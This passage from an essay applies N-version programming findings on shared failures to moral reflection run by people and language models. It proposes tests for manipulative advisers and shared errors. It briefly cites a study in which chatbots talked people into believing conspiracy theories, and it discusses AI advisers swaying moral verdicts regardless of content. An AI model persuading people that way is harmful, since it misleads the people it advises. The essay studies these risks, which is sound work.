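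*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students, testing 48 versions from five agent systems in three programming languages. Versions failed together on 429 tests out of a million, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

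Majority votes among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting removed the unusual errors, so no group of three failed more than 419 tests, although the worst single version failed 10,469. But it left the common ones almost unchanged. The 32% of groups that had any failures failed about 416 tests on average, presumably because at least two of their members had made the same common mistake.

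### When a different method helps

The explanation for these coincidences is that some problems are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that even if two programs are developed independently, a failure by one suggests that the problem is hard, which makes a failure by the other more likely. If θ is the chance that a run errs on a given question, and two runs err independently on that question, the chance that both err on a randomly chosen question is

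(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every question is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to versions that developers deliberately produce by different methods. For methods A and B, the chance that both err becomes

(average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

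The covariance is negative if questions that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In this invented example, half the questions are about family and half about strangers:

| | Family | Strangers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A errs | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Method B errs | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Two runs of A both err | 0.01% | 0.81% | 0.41% |
| One run of A and one of B both err | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

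If the errors were independent, both runs would err 0.25% of the time, so the mixed pair does better than independent runs would. Littlewood and colleagues suspect this may be only a mathematical curiosity, since nobody could justify assuming it for a real system. A smaller benefit is more realistic. If two methods are equally good on average but find different questions hard, two runs are less likely to err together when they use different methods than when they use the same one, even if the covariance is positive.

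Method B must still be accurate enough, however. If it erred on 40% of the family questions and 8% of the others, it would still be weak where A is strong, but A and B would both err 0.56% of the time, more often than two runs of A would.

These results apply to systems that work if at least one version is right, such as a reactor that shuts down when either of two programs detects danger. For a majority vote, where two out of three versions must be right, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods. Suppose there are six equally common kinds of question. Method A always errs on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each method is wrong a third of the time, but the majority is wrong half the time.

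Varied runs may therefore be more useful as a source of objections than as votes. Before doing something irreversible, a civilisation could pause if any one kind of mind rejects the plan, and examine the reasons. Some objections would be false alarms.

### Mixing language models

Changing the model makes runs differ more than changing its instructions does. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all five came from one model, the share was 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions hardly changed which tests the programs failed.

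Failures also coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allowed. This is a bad sign for moral reflection, because the questions where it seems most needed, such as what people owe to digital minds, are far from ordinary experience.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 open models and found that assigning them different personas lowered their accuracy. Teams of different models did benefit from their variety, but they got the whole benefit by voting without discussion. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate consistently made models more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. If these results carry over to moral questions, giving one model five personas is a poor substitute for using five different models, and even different models should reflect separately before they discuss.

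### Planting a bad argument

Organisers can also test directly for shared weaknesses. The tests below are still only proposals for long moral reflection, though researchers have tried similar ones on short questions.

One test is to plant a persuasive but invalid argument and count the runs that adopt it. For example, someone might tell Anna that any gift to her sister would honour their shared life, so honouring that life requires a gift. This doesn't follow, because she could honour it by writing a letter. The organisers could randomly give the argument to 50 of 100 runs. If 30 of those favour the sister, compared with 20 of the others, the argument has probably changed about ten verdicts. Repeating the test with different advisers and kinds of mind would show which make a run less likely to adopt the argument. The organisers would also need a bad argument for giving to strangers, since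 Anna may accept the first one only because she likes its conclusion.

The closest existing experiment is *Who Flips?* (2026), which had models write arguments of various lengths for wrong answers and counted how often seven leading models changed their answers. A planted argument should be detailed, because *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept objections that gave more reasoning, whether or not it was correct.

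The organisers can only plant arguments that they recognise as invalid, so the test leaves out any argument that would fool them too, which is the kind most likely to mislead every run. The test also involves deceiving people or simulated minds, possibly for a long time. It would be fairer to use separate runs, obtain consent in advance and tell the participants afterwards. But participants who expect a trick may be more careful than usual, so the result may be too favourable.

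### Questions with known answers

Another test is to give every kind of mind the same questions with known answers and measure how strongly their errors correlate. Researchers already do this with language models, and the results could help organisers choose minds that err on different questions.

But a low correlation on factual questions may not carry over to ethics. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones, so an adviser who has little effect on participants' answers to arithmetic questions may have a large effect on their answers about Anna's will. Moral questions that nearly everyone now considers settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, aren't much better as a test, because a modern participant will remember the accepted answer. Organisers could train a model only on texts written before abolition and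 see where its reflections lead, but they would still be judging the results by present-day views.

Rare joint errors are also hard to rule out. To be 99% confident that two kinds of mind err together on fewer than one question in 1,000, the organisers would need about 4,600 questions without a single joint error. They probably couldn't find that many moral questions whose answers nobody disputes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence between programs that must almost never fail.

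### Arguing for opposite conclusions

Carlsmith considers a criterion he credits to discussion with Carl Shulman. If a way of persuading someone would have worked whatever its content, that counts against its legitimacy. For example, an orator who can convince an audience of anything is a poor guide to what they should believe.

This suggests having the same adviser argue for strangers in half the runs and for the sister in the other half. If 80% of the runs in each half end up on the adviser's side, the adviser's skill probably matters more than the case for either side. If the argument for strangers convinces 80% and the argument for the sister only 30%, the content seems to make a difference. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a related experiment on people, which found that chatbots could talk them into believing conspiracy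 theories and not only out of them.

Success on both sides is less suspicious in ethics than in factual matters. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) found that models' arguments were less logically sound when they had to defend factual falsehoods than when the topic was debatable. A debatable moral question may have good arguments on both sides, and a thoughtful person might accept whichever they hear. The test would then reveal an under-defined value instead of a manipulative adviser.

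Carlsmith also notes that ordinary attachments fail the criterion to some extent. People love their home town, but they would have loved another if they had grown up there. Anna would presumably have loved a different sister just as much. If the organisers dismissed every value of hers that could have had different content, they would weaken the case for her sister before the reflection began.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an argument is sound, because some bad ideas may persuade people through their content. Carlsmith makes this point with an imaginary novel that turns readers into egoists. There may be no equally effective novel that turns them into altruists, so the egoist novel would pass the test even if it were brainwashing. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports a mild version of this among language models. They accepted some false claims under all six persuasion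 strategies and in the baseline condition, which suggests that the models were vulnerable to the claims themselves rather than to any technique.

### Comparing processes that share few causes

The organisers could also compare their runs with a process that shares as little as possible with them. Suppose 100 simulated runs with an AI adviser give strangers 45% of the money on average, while 100 people who reflect without any AI give them 60%. If individual drift is typically 20 points in both groups, chance would produce a gap of only about 3 points. The other 12 or so points must come from something that differs between the groups.

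Comparing group averages can reveal drift that comparing runs within one group would miss, but it doesn't show which group drifted. Neither may have drifted if the groups started with different but equally acceptable values. The comparison also misses any drift that moved both groups equally, just as comparing two runs in the same group misses drift they share.

Another language model would be a poor judge between the groups because it may share their mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) instead trains a simple classifier on patterns in models' behaviour during debates to predict when the majority is wrong. This is a good way to avoid shared reasoning, but the classifier has to learn from debates with known answers.

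### What variety costs

To make the runs less alike, organisers eventually have to include minds that they expect to reason worse. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) compared combining answers from six different models with combining six answers from the best one. On a test of instruction-following, the mixed group scored 59.1% and the single model 65.7%. The tradeoff isn't specific to those models, which are now old. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a case in which a varied group with an average accuracy of 72% gets a question right, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its members share an error. Whether variety improves the result depends on how accurate the models are and how much their errors overlap, neither of which organisers of moral reflections know.

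Suppose runs of one kind of mind share a drift of typically 8 points, and runs of another kind share an unrelated drift of typically 20. With enough runs of each kind to average out individual drift, the better kind alone has a typical error of 8 points, while an equal mix has one of 10.8. Giving the better kind 86% of the weight would reduce the error to 7.4, but choosing that weight requires knowing which kind is better and by how much.

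With the equal mix, though, the organisers will see that something is wrong, because the two groups' averages will typically differ by about 21 points. If they use only the better kind, their answer will be more accurate, but they will have no sign that it is typically 8 points off. The designer therefore has to choose between a disagreement that makes the decision harder and the risk that a wrong decision will look safe.

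Choosing participants only for how much they disagree won't solve this, because a participant who answers at random disagrees with everybody and adds nothing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier research on combining classifiers, which found that measures of diversity were not generally useful for building better groups.

A reasonable compromise is to let the less trusted minds raise objections without giving them an equal vote. If someone who despises foreigners spots a factual error about charities, the organisers can check it without adopting that person's values. They should be slow to exclude anyone completely, since a committee of Athenian citizens might well have dismissed an abolitionist as too unreasonable.

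### Drift in every available mind

Knight and Leveson checked the 27 versions' answers against those of another program that had already passed several million tests. They acknowledged that their experiment would not detect a fault shared by all 28 programs, because every version would give the same wrong answer as the program used to mark it, and they would count that as a success.

Organisers of moral reflections have the same difficulty with any drift that affects every available kind of mind. People write the planted arguments and decide which moral answers count as known. Language models learned largely from human writing, so even runs by people and runs by models have a lot in common. If evolution left all humans unable to take some kind of suffering seriously, that suffering might be missing from the reading lists, the answer keys and the objections. Every run might then leave it out,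 however the organisers combined people, models, advisers and methods.
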